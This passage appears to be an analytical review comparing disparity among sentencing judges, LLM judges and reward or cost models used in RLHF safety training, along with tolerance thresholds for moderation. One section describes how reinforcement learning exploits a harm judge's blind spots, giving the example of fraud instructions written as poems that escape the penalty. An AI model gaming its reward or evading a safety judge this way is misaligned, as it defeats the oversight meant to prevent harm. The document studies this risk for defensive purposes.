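The cases should include a few in which the guideline gives a result that most experts consider wrong. A judge that departs from an advisory guideline in those cases, and almost nowhere else, is using it well. A binding guideline would remove the disparity between judges that depart and judges that don't, but it would do so by making every judge give the wrong sentence.

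Researchers have completed parts of this design. Han and Kim compared different wordings of a rubric but always gave the judges one. Chun and Elkins kept the decision rules in every version. Soni and colleagues tested the calculation but not the sentence. Adding general legal principles to a prompt reduced the gap between heterosexual and LGBTQ defendants, but principles don't prescribe a range. None of these studies gave the same models the same cases with no guideline, with an advisory one and with a binding one. With 20 cases, six models and five runs in each of the four conditions, the full comparison would take 2,400 requests. Han and Kim made more than fifty times as many for $237, although court files would cost more to process than news summaries because they are longer.

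## Reward models as sources of penalties

Because of how developers usually train reward models, their scores have no fixed meaning outside the model. A month in prison, by contrast, is the same length whichever judge imposes it, and a rubric usually describes what an LLM judge's scores mean. If one reward model gives a good answer a 3 and another gives it −20, the second isn't necessarily harsher. Comparing reward models' average scores the way researchers compare judges' average sentences would therefore be a mistake.

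### Scores without a fixed zero

Developers typically fit a reward model to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

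Only the difference between the scores matters. If c is any constant, (score of A + c) − (score of B + c) is the same as score of A − score of B. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the formula never compares answers to different prompts. Here are two invented reward models:

| Request | Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an insult | Refusal | 2 | 2 |
| Write an insult | The insult | 0 | 0 |
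| Plan a fraud | Refusal | 1 | 6 |
| Plan a fraud | The plan | −2 | 3 |

Both models give the refusal an 88 percent probability of being preferred to the insult and a 95 percent probability of being preferred to the fraud plan, so they fit the training data equally well. But model 1 scores the fraud plan below the insult, while model 2 scores it above. No number of pairwise choices could show which order is right.

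Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when combining several reward models. They added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This makes scores comparable across models but not across cases, because two seriously harmful answers to one prompt and two harmless answers to another would both average about zero.

The free constants are harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning. Training changes the model's answers but not the prompts, and each prompt's constant shifts the reward for every possible answer equally. The constants matter when someone compares rewards across prompts, for example to block everything below a cut-off or to decide which of two incidents was worse.

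Scores still carry some information across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled answers to 378 prompts and had six public reward models each select the top 30 percent. On a scale from 0 to 4, human helpfulness ratings of the selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score before selection lowered all six averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The score differences between prompts therefore partly reflected real differences in helpfulness, even for the three models trained only on pairs of answers.

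Score thresholds carried over less well. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30 percent of the answers in one half of the first collection kept 46 to 60 percent of the answers in a second collection. The second collection may contain better answers, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

Training on ratings of single answers helps set the constant that a reward model adds to its scores for each prompt. In a matched experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without each prompt's average human rating. The models that learned the averages were slightly worse at ordering answers to the same prompt (75.3 against 76.1 percent correct for the larger size) but selected better answers across prompts. A developer who looked only at accuracy on pairs would have chosen the model that was worse across prompts.

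### Cost models and the border of harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used labels to fix the zero for harm. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm, with higher costs for more harmful answers. Crowdworkers compared answers in pairs and also labelled each answer separately. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Training combined the pairwise formula with a second one:

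probability that an answer is harmful = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−cost)

A cost of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, and a cost of 2 means 88 percent. Adding a constant to every cost would now change these probabilities, so the constant is no longer arbitrary.

The labels set the boundary between harmless and harmful answers, but they don't measure how harmful an answer is. A high cost can mean that an answer is gravely harmful or only that it is clearly harmful. For example, a crude insult could receive a higher cost than an ambiguous passage about a dangerous chemical. The pairwise comparisons can't correct this because they cover only answers to the same prompt.

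The cost model was also better at telling safe answers from harmful ones than at ranking answers by harm. The version that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds of their experiment correctly classified 86 percent of answers as safe or harmful, but identified the more harmful answer in only 70 percent of pairs. The crowdworkers found safety difficult to judge too, agreeing with one another about 67 percent of the time.

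*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that pairwise comparisons force the cost model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost, and it shows two safe answers that the model wrongly scored as unsafe. The formula doesn't strictly require this error, since costs of −3 and −1 would rank two answers and still mark both as safe. But a model trained on both comparisons and safety labels can fit one less well in order to fit the other better. The paper instead proposes training only on the safe and unsafe labels, which discards the information about which answer is worse. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost, it reduced harm much less than their combined method.

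During training, the cost becomes a penalty. The language model learns, in effect, to maximise

reward − λ × cost

where λ rises while the average cost is above a chosen limit and falls when it is below. An answer with a cost of 2 loses one point when λ is 0.5 and four points when λ is 2. The same answer can therefore receive a different penalty later in training because the model's other answers have changed. In a court this would be an unwarranted disparity. Here it is deliberate, because the aim is to control the model's average behaviour and no single answer has a claim to equal treatment. Over three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 percent.

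### Graded severity labels

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, went beyond safe and unsafe. People and AI together labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, sorting the harmful ones into three levels, and the researchers trained a classifier to predict the labels. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels at a level that were correct, and recall is the share of the cases at that level that it found:

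| Level | Definition, shortened | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, no law broken | 52% | 47% |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death; needs professional or government intervention | 77% | 85% |
| Severe | Extremely serious, far-reaching harm to groups; needs national or international resources | 71% | 64% |

The classifier did best on moderate harm and missed more than a third of the severe cases. The definitions class one person's death as moderate harm, so the scale measures how widely a harm spreads as well as how bad it is for each victim, and it would not suit a homicide court.

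Ji and colleagues also compared a cost model's scores with safety grades from human annotators, who treated grades of 3 or lower as unsafe. The average cost rose as grades worsened, crossing zero between grades 4 and 3. This is encouraging evidence that costs follow severity, but it comes from one cost model, and we can infer little about individual cases from an average trend.

Later work often takes its severity grades from a model or a formula. *MME-Safety* (2026) used only GPT-4o to rate severity from 0 to 10, and gave many items the rating of a related item. *MedPRMBench* (2026) assigns severity levels to medical reasoning errors by a fixed rule and warns that physicians did not rate them independently. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the best accuracy at ordering answers by severity, but it built most of its test pairs with the same procedure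 as its training pairs.

Some scales measure something other than severity, or combine severity with another factor. The reward rubric in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a 5 to any answer that completely fulfils a harmful request, so a requested slur and working malware get the same score. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines severity with likelihood, and its top level includes moderate harm that is very likely.

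Even when experts grade severity, researchers still have to choose how much worse each level is than the one below it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) had medical experts grade actions and then weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of systems stable, but a stable ranking doesn't establish that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones.

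None of these works had several reward models score answers to different prompts that people had independently graded for severity. The *Poolwise* design would suit such a test if severity grades replaced the helpfulness ratings.

### Comparing one reward model with another

A fixed reward model gives the same text the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers, so it has no occasion differences. Chance affects the model during training through the random seed, which can set the initial weights and the order of the data. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained one configuration, 15 to 19 percent of answer pairs changed order. Each retrained model keeps producing the same scores, so a difference caused by chance in training becomes a stable pattern difference.

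Level differences between reward models remain, but they are mostly uninformative. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked ten public reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The table gives four of them, with standard deviations calculated from the published variances:

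| Reward model | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | −30.4 | 3.5 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B, version 0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| URM Llama 8B | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| QRM Llama 8B | 16.6 | 3.1 |

Before comparing such models, researchers should have them all score the same answers and then standardise each model's scores:

standardised score = (score − that model's average) ÷ that model's standard deviation

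A two-point gap is about 0.6 standard deviations for the first Skywork model and about 11 for URM. If two models' standardised scores correlate at r, their average squared difference is 2(1 − r), so the typical gap is 0.63 standard deviations when r is 0.8. Part of this gap may come from the free constants. Subtracting each prompt's average score before standardising removes these constants, but also removes any real difference in severity between prompts.

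Standardising scores makes every model's average zero, so standardised scores can't show which model is harsher. Comparing harshness requires a common measure, such as the share of harmless answers, as labelled by people, that each model would penalise at its operating threshold.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five random seeds for the initial training on general text and five for the later training on preferences. On the two tasks with preference data, the models' accuracies on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when they picked the best of 16 answers, two models with different initial training chose the same one only 39 to 45 percent of the time, compared with 55 to 70 percent for models that shared their initial training.

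Some of these disagreements may be harmless, because the best few answers can be almost equally good. But *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models give different scores to answers that people rate as similar in quality. Training on those scores could teach a language model to favour one answer for no good reason.

Comparisons of raw scores are weaker evidence. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) shows that ten reward models trained with the same data and settings gave widely different scores to one answer about the creators of Superman. Since this is a single answer, the differences could come from each model adding a different constant to all its scores for that prompt.

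Public reward models also differ in what they reward and penalize. In the one-word test, Christian and colleagues found that a model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and its lowest mainly to slurs and words for violence. The same developer's model built on Meta's Llama gave high scores to "freedom" and its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, so comparing them would not expose this error. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that value differences between Llama and Gemma reward models persisted when the researchers controlled the source and amount of preference data.

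Mixing model families doesn't always produce independent errors. In *OSReward* (2026), 27 judges assessed whether agents had completed computer tasks. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.73 within families and 0.71 across them, and the best judges struggled with the same difficult cases.

### Rewarding sentencing reasoning

Developers can avoid the free constant by using an LLM judge with a written scale as the reward source. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* did this, using Qwen3-32B to rate the facts a smaller model had picked out. On the 200 cases that the three legal experts also rated, Qwen's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' combined rating, DeepSeek-V3's at 0.45 and GPT-4o's at 0.32. The experts' scores correlated at 0.64 with one another. A combined rating is normally less noisy than one expert's, so Qwen was probably somewhat further behind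 the experts than 0.59 and 0.64 suggest.

The researchers limited the judge's influence by making its rating only a fifth of the reward:

reward = 0.8 × outcome + 0.2 × judge's rating

The outcome is 1 if the predicted sentence falls in the correct range and 0 otherwise, and the rating runs from 0 to 1. A correct sentence earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2, whatever the rating. Training also compared several attempts at the same case, so a judge that lowered every attempt's rating by the same amount would have had no effect.

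At the last checkpoint of this comparison, the model predicted the correct range in 38.4 percent of cases with the judge and 36.2 percent without it. It also did better with the judge at every earlier checkpoint after training began. But the judge never assessed the length of the sentence, and most decisions about harm have no recorded correct outcome that could limit the judge's errors.

### Why training finds a reward model's errors

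Suppose 16 answers are equally good and a reward model's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The errors mostly cancel in an average over all 16 answers. But the highest score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, because it belongs to the answer with the largest error in its favor.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this effect by having one of their largest reward models pick the best of 64 summaries. The model gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for random summaries. Reward models with different initial training gave the same picks an average of only 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain appeared only in the first model's scores.

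Reinforcement learning can amplify a judge's errors because it changes which answers the language model writes. Suppose a harm judge misses fraud instructions when they are written as a poem. This hardly matters in a report on ordinary traffic, where fraud instructions almost never take that form. In training, however, a model that happens to write such a poem is rewarded for helpfulness and escapes the harm penalty, so it learns to write more of them. An error that affected one answer in ten thousand can then affect a large share.

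A fixed reward model makes the same mistake every time, so a language model can learn to exploit it, and consistent scoring does not prevent this. If a judge's errors vary randomly from run to run, a phrasing that scores too high by chance will probably not do so again, and the errors average out over many training steps.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the risk with three possible answers, the worst of which has the least reliable score. They simulated noisy scores 1,000 times, and in 39 percent of cases, training directly on those scores gave a worse result than choosing an answer at random. Limiting how far training could shift the model towards answers with uncertain scores reduced this to 0.15 percent. These figures come from an invented example, and the method needs a good estimate of each score's uncertainty.

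Averaging several reward models also helps. When a single reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model rated the selection above the original model's summary 85 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when the selection used the average score of five reward models with different initial training. But averaging didn't remove errors that the five shared. In a conversation task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training on the averaged scores, about half of the language model's answers were lists.

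Penalties for harm can be exploited in the same way. The *PKU-SafeRLHF* classifier missed 36 percent of severe cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the missed cases have something in common. If they do, a language model trained against the classifier could learn to produce more of them, and the classifier's accuracy on the original data wouldn't reveal this. To detect it, people would have to grade a sample of the language model's answers after training.

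## How much disparity is tolerable

Judges will never agree perfectly, so anyone who relies on them must decide how much disagreement to accept. One could use the width that federal law allows for a sentencing range as the limit, require LLM judges to disagree no more than people do, limit how many decisions depend on the choice of judge, or set a minimum for a reliability statistic. The same judges can meet one of these standards and fail another.

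### The 25 percent rule

Under 28 U.S.C. 994(b)(2), the top of a federal sentencing range may exceed the bottom by at most 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater. The six-month limit applies to ranges that start below 24 months, such as 21 to 27 months, and the 25 percent limit applies to ranges that start higher, such as 100 to 125 months. A range that starts at 30 years or more may extend to life.

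The six-month figure was a political compromise and was not based on evidence of how finely judges can tell cases apart. The 1984 Act had only the 25 percent limit, which would have produced ranges such as 30 to 37.5 days for minor offences. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's staff paper, the *Simplification Draft Paper*, the Commission asked Congress in 1986 to allow a full year. The Justice Department resisted, and Congress settled on six months. President Reagan signed the change with "serious reservations" because he thought it gave judges too much discretion.

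The rule permits large differences. In a range of 6 to 12 months, one offender can get twice the sentence of an identical offender. In a range of 100 to 125 months, their sentences can differ by 25 months. The average difference between two judges would be only about 8 months, though, if both spread their sentences evenly across that range.

The rule also applies only after a judge has decided the offence level and criminal history. In 1995 a committee of federal judges suggested letting courts choose an increase of one to four levels for a defendant's role in the crime. A first offender who started at level 20 could then have received anything from 37 to 63 months. The longest of these sentences is 70 percent above the shortest, though the range for each level satisfies the rule. The Commission's staff objected that a limit on the final range alone would do little to restrain disparity.

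Since *Booker*, the U.S. Sentencing Commission has had to follow the limit when it writes the sentencing table, but judges can impose sentences outside it. The Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range Over Time* shows that the share of sentences within the guideline range fell from 51.4 percent in 2019 to 41.9 percent in 2022 before recovering.

A platform could apply the 25 percent rule to penalties with a true zero, such as the length of a suspension. The rule makes no sense for severity ratings. On a scale from 1 to 10, a 5 is 25 percent above a 4, but if the scale ran from 0 to 9, the same two judgments would be a 4 and a 3, which are 33 percent apart.

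### No worse than people

Many researchers treat agreement between people as the standard for LLM judges. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two people marked models' answers right or wrong and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. The LLM judges agreed with each person at 0.79 to 0.81, so they met the standard. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, which comparing kappas does not reveal.

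A model can exceed the human standard and still judge badly. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated with the human raters' scores better than the raters' scores correlated with each other. The paper calls it "wrong-headed" to conclude that the model represents the average person better than a single rater does. The model overrated the best systems and underrated the worst, and the paper attributes the high correlation to this exaggeration. The correlation did not reveal the exaggeration, since stretching every score in proportion would leave a correlation unchanged. For the same reason, the paper's explanation holds only if the model's random errors grew less than the gaps between systems.

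The standard also depends on which people set it. Afrasyab's two clinicians disagreed so much about the same health answers that a model could look lenient compared with one and normal compared with the other. The federal judges in the 1974 experiment gave one bank robber between 5 and 18 years. A panel of models that ranged from 6 to 17 years would be slightly more consistent than the judges, but Congress reformed sentencing because it found disparity of this kind unacceptable.

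Some human variation cannot be defended. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, cite research finding that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. They use such findings to ask what critics of legal AI are comparing it with. In an experiment by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, people and models answered questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculated that the typical person was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer, and that three models were 20 to 24 points from it.

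Human performance is a fair benchmark for deciding whether to replace people with a model if the comparison includes errors as well as disagreement, but the comparison can't show that either option is good enough.

### How often the decision changes

A third approach is to count the decisions that would change if another judge had the case. Suppose a platform blocks messages rated 7 or more, and that each judge's score is the message's average score plus an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If one judge blocks a message with probability p, two judges split with probability 2p(1 − p):

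| Average score of the message | Chance that one judge blocks it | Chance that two judges split |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 4% |
| 6 | 16% | 27% |
| 6.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 98% | 4% |

The judges' scores differ by 1.1 points on average in every row. Whether this matters depends on how close the message is to the threshold, so no single tolerance for disagreement in scores suits every use.

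The overall rate of split decisions can also mislead. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 messages, 90,000 have an average score of 3, 7,000 have 5, 2,000 have 6.5, and 1,000 have 9. Two judges would split on only 1.2 percent of them. But each judge would block about 1,756 messages, and the other judge would have allowed 607 of those. More than a third of the users whose messages were blocked would therefore have been blocked because of which judge they got. A tolerance should be set as a share of the people penalized, as well as a share of everyone judged.

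If the judges' errors are correlated, they split less often, but only because they make more of the same mistakes.

Changing the penalties can help as much as changing the judges. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Historical Introduction to the Guidelines Manual* (2025) explains that neighbouring sentencing ranges overlap, so a one-level difference in offence level may not change the sentence. The guidelines also divide sums of money into many small steps, so it matters less whether a fraud involved $10,000 or $11,000. A platform could similarly add a warning or a delay as a step between allowing a message and blocking it, so that a one-point difference would have smaller consequences.

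### Reliability cut-offs

Researchers often interpret kappa with labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The kappa values for the LLM judges in *CulturalRiddles* fell on both sides of 0.80, though a difference of 0.02 is smaller than the study's margin of error.

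More importantly, kappa gives the same weight to a missed threat and a blocked joke. Here two judges each assess 1,000 messages from different collections:

| Judge | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 900 | 0.73 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 900 | 0.73 |

Judge A misses 40 percent of the harmful messages. Judge B catches all of them but also flags 40 harmless ones. Both have the same kappa, because kappa doesn't change when the judge's labels and the correct labels are swapped. An operator looking for bomb threats would want B, while one that deletes accounts automatically might prefer A, yet both judges would pass a kappa cut-off of 0.7 for either job. A cut-off is useful only if someone has first worked out how much harm each kind of error does.

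### The argument for less disparity

All four standards assume that less disparity is better. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Like cases should receive like treatment.
2. When two judges give the same case different penalties, no relevant fact explains the difference.
3. A system in which judges differ less is therefore fairer, if nothing else gets worse.
4. Common rules or a single model can make judges differ less without making anything else worse.

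Few people dispute that like cases should be treated alike, but unlike cases should also be treated differently. When the U.S. Sentencing Commission wrote its guidelines, it noted that "sentencing every offender to five years" would be uniform but would destroy proportionality. Suppose half of all offenders deserve two years and half deserve eight. If judges' sentences are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, their mean squared error is 4. Giving everyone five years removes all disparity between judges but raises the error to 9.

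Defenders of uniformity can reply that this counts only against crude rules. More detailed rules can treat a robber with a gun differently from one without, and give each fact the same weight in every court. But the Commission warned that every extra distinction requires another finding, and that courts would make these findings differently in similar cases, "thereby reintroducing the very disparity that the guidelines were designed to reduce". It concluded that no solution was completely satisfying and chose fairly broad categories.

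The claim that no relevant fact explains a difference between judges can also be disputed, because judges can lawfully disagree about which facts are relevant. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Introduction, Authority, and General Application Principles* (2025) explains that Congress told the Commission that family ties and employment are generally inappropriate reasons for recommending prison or a longer term. Those limits do not apply to the sentencing court, which must consider the defendant's history and characteristics. One judge may therefore shorten a sentence because the defendant has young children while another declines to, and both follow the law.

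A defender of uniformity can answer that the defendant's children should carry the same weight in every courtroom, whatever that weight is. This is a strong reply, but someone still has to choose the weight. The Commission avoided choosing between theories of punishment by starting from past practice, including data from 10,000 presentence investigations. Averaging those data could reduce the variation between judges, but it also carried over errors that the judges shared. For example, the Commission found that courts had punished economic crimes less severely than other apparently equivalent conduct, and it departed from the data to correct this.

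### When models agree

The claim that a single model makes nothing else worse is the most doubtful step in the argument. Models often agree with each other more than people do, and Arbel and Hoffman tested whether the models' shared answers were correct. They took three real contracts, hid a clause in each, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four possible outcomes. The researchers knew the right answer because the parties had written it into the hidden clause.

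The readers were 465 laypeople, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six models that each ran 20 times. Laypeople chose correctly 55 percent of the time, lawyers about 59 percent and models 88 percent. The models' answers also varied less than the people's, so greater uniformity came with greater accuracy in this experiment.

In a second test, on 119 recent contracts, the six models averaged 87 percent accuracy. All six gave the same answer on 89 of the contracts, and 87 of those unanimous answers (98 percent) were right, so unanimity was good evidence that an answer was correct.

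The models' errors were correlated, however, at 0.54 on average, and all six models missed the same five contracts. If each model had erred independently on 13 percent of contracts, the chance that all six would miss even one contract in common would have been below one in a thousand. In an exploratory analysis, another model classified all five hidden clauses as reversing the usual legal or commercial rule. One, for example, let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. The six models recovered 94 percent of the clauses that followed convention and 60 percent of those that reversed it.

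People make this mistake too. Most of the lawyers who misjudged a contract for bottles chose the arrangement that is normal in the trade. But models can also share an error that people make much less often. All 84 model runs that judged the bottle contract correctly then got a question about the price wrong.

Agreement between judges was weaker evidence of a correct answer in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. On 300 pairs from the safety collection PKU-SafeRLHF, the average judge matched the reference label 71 percent of the time. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 80 percent of the time, but the actual majority was right 68 percent of the time. The drop from 71 to 68 percent could be chance. The shortfall from 80 percent is too large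 to be chance, and probably arose because the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.60.

Using models from different makers did not solve the problem. On a general benchmark, the errors of frontier models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Apollo's best panels for coding logs did mix developers, so the benefit seems to depend on the task. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges made from five smaller models with two prompts each. Their errors correlated at only 0.21, but by the formula

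effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

they still provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, because every judge that gets a mislabeled case right appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels at random and found that the correlation among the ten smaller judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. This is less reassuring for the three frontier judges on the general benchmark, because they missed only 8 percent of pairs and a few wrong labels could account for many of those misses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also lists disagreement among the human raters as a possible cause of shared errors, along with overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top marks.

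### One model and no second opinion

If a platform uses one model for everyone, no user is unlucky in the draw, but a user whom the model misjudges has nowhere else to go. Kleinberg and Raghavan discussed this kind of problem in 2021 under the name "algorithmic monoculture". Correlated errors cause much the same trouble even when a different model hears the appeal. If two judges are each wrong with probability p and their errors correlate at r, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is r + (1 − r)p. With the figures for GPT, Claude and Grok, this gives:

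| Material | Each judge's error rate | Appeal also wrong, if errors were independent | Appeal also wrong, at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | 8% | 8% | 60% |
| Safety pairs | 29% | 29% | 72% |

A weaker judge can give a more independent opinion. On the general benchmark, the errors of frontier and smaller models correlated at only 0.07. By a similar calculation, a typical smaller model would repeat a little under half of a frontier judge's mistakes. But it would overturn about a third of the frontier judge's correct decisions, so it is better suited to flagging cases for a person to check than to deciding appeals.

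Supporters of a single model have two good replies. First, concentrating errors in one judge does not increase their number, and if the model is more accurate than the average person it replaces, fewer people receive a wrong decision. Second, a developer can correct a shared error everywhere at once.

People can correct an error only after someone notices it, though, and disagreement helps them notice. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed on 27 percent of the answers on which two LLM judges split, 8.4 times the rate for answers on which the judges agreed. Copies of one model that always give the same answer provide no such warning. A platform that removes every visible disagreement therefore loses an easy way to find its hard cases.

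Some proposals for courts preserve a second opinion. *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines*, a study that matched federal judges with the offenders they sentenced, recommends appeal panels of judges with different ideologies. Arbel and Hoffman want each side in a contract dispute to disclose its model, version and prompt so that the other side can run its own test, with a human judge deciding. They accept that a panel of models can replicate a result but not independently verify it. An operator of LLM judges could follow the same principle by telling users which rule they broke and having people review their appeals.

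### A tolerance for blocking messages

The platform with 100,000 messages can serve as an example of setting a tolerance. Assume that its mix of messages and the judges' errors are as described above, and that the 1,000 messages with an average score of 9 are truly dangerous. Blocking a harmless message is an inconvenience, while missing a dangerous one could lead to injury. The operator therefore sets two limits:

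- A second judge would let through no more than 10 percent of the messages that the system blocks automatically.
- No more than one in 500 dangerous messages gets through without a person seeing it.

A single threshold of 7 fails both tests. A second judge would let through 35 percent of the messages the first blocked, and about one dangerous message in 44 would get through. Averaging four judges with independent errors would meet the limit on dangerous messages. However, a second panel of four would still let through 20 percent of the messages the first panel blocked, because many of them lie close to the threshold.

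Sending uncertain cases to people works better. With an automatic block at 8, a second judge would let through 12 percent of the blocked messages, which is slightly too many. At 8.5 the figure is 7 percent. If people also review everything from 6 up to 8.5, the result is:

| Score | Action | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or more | Automatic block | 739 |
| 6 to 8.5 | Human review | 2,875 |
| Below 6 | Allowed | 96,386 |

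About one dangerous message in 740 now scores below 6, so the system meets both limits, but people must review 2.9 percent of messages. Reviewers will disagree too, so the operator should have two people decide the same sample of cases and apply a similar limit to their disagreements.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the judges' errors are independent and average zero. Suppose every judge underrates threats written in a certain slang by three points. A dangerous message in that slang would have an average score of 6 instead of 9, and half of these messages would go undetected. The judges would still differ by the same 1.1 points, so no measure of disparity would reveal the problem. The operator needs a separate test on messages that people have graded as dangerous, including many in slang. To be 95 percent confident that the model misses no more than one in 500, the operator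 would need to test about 1,500 such messages and find no misses.
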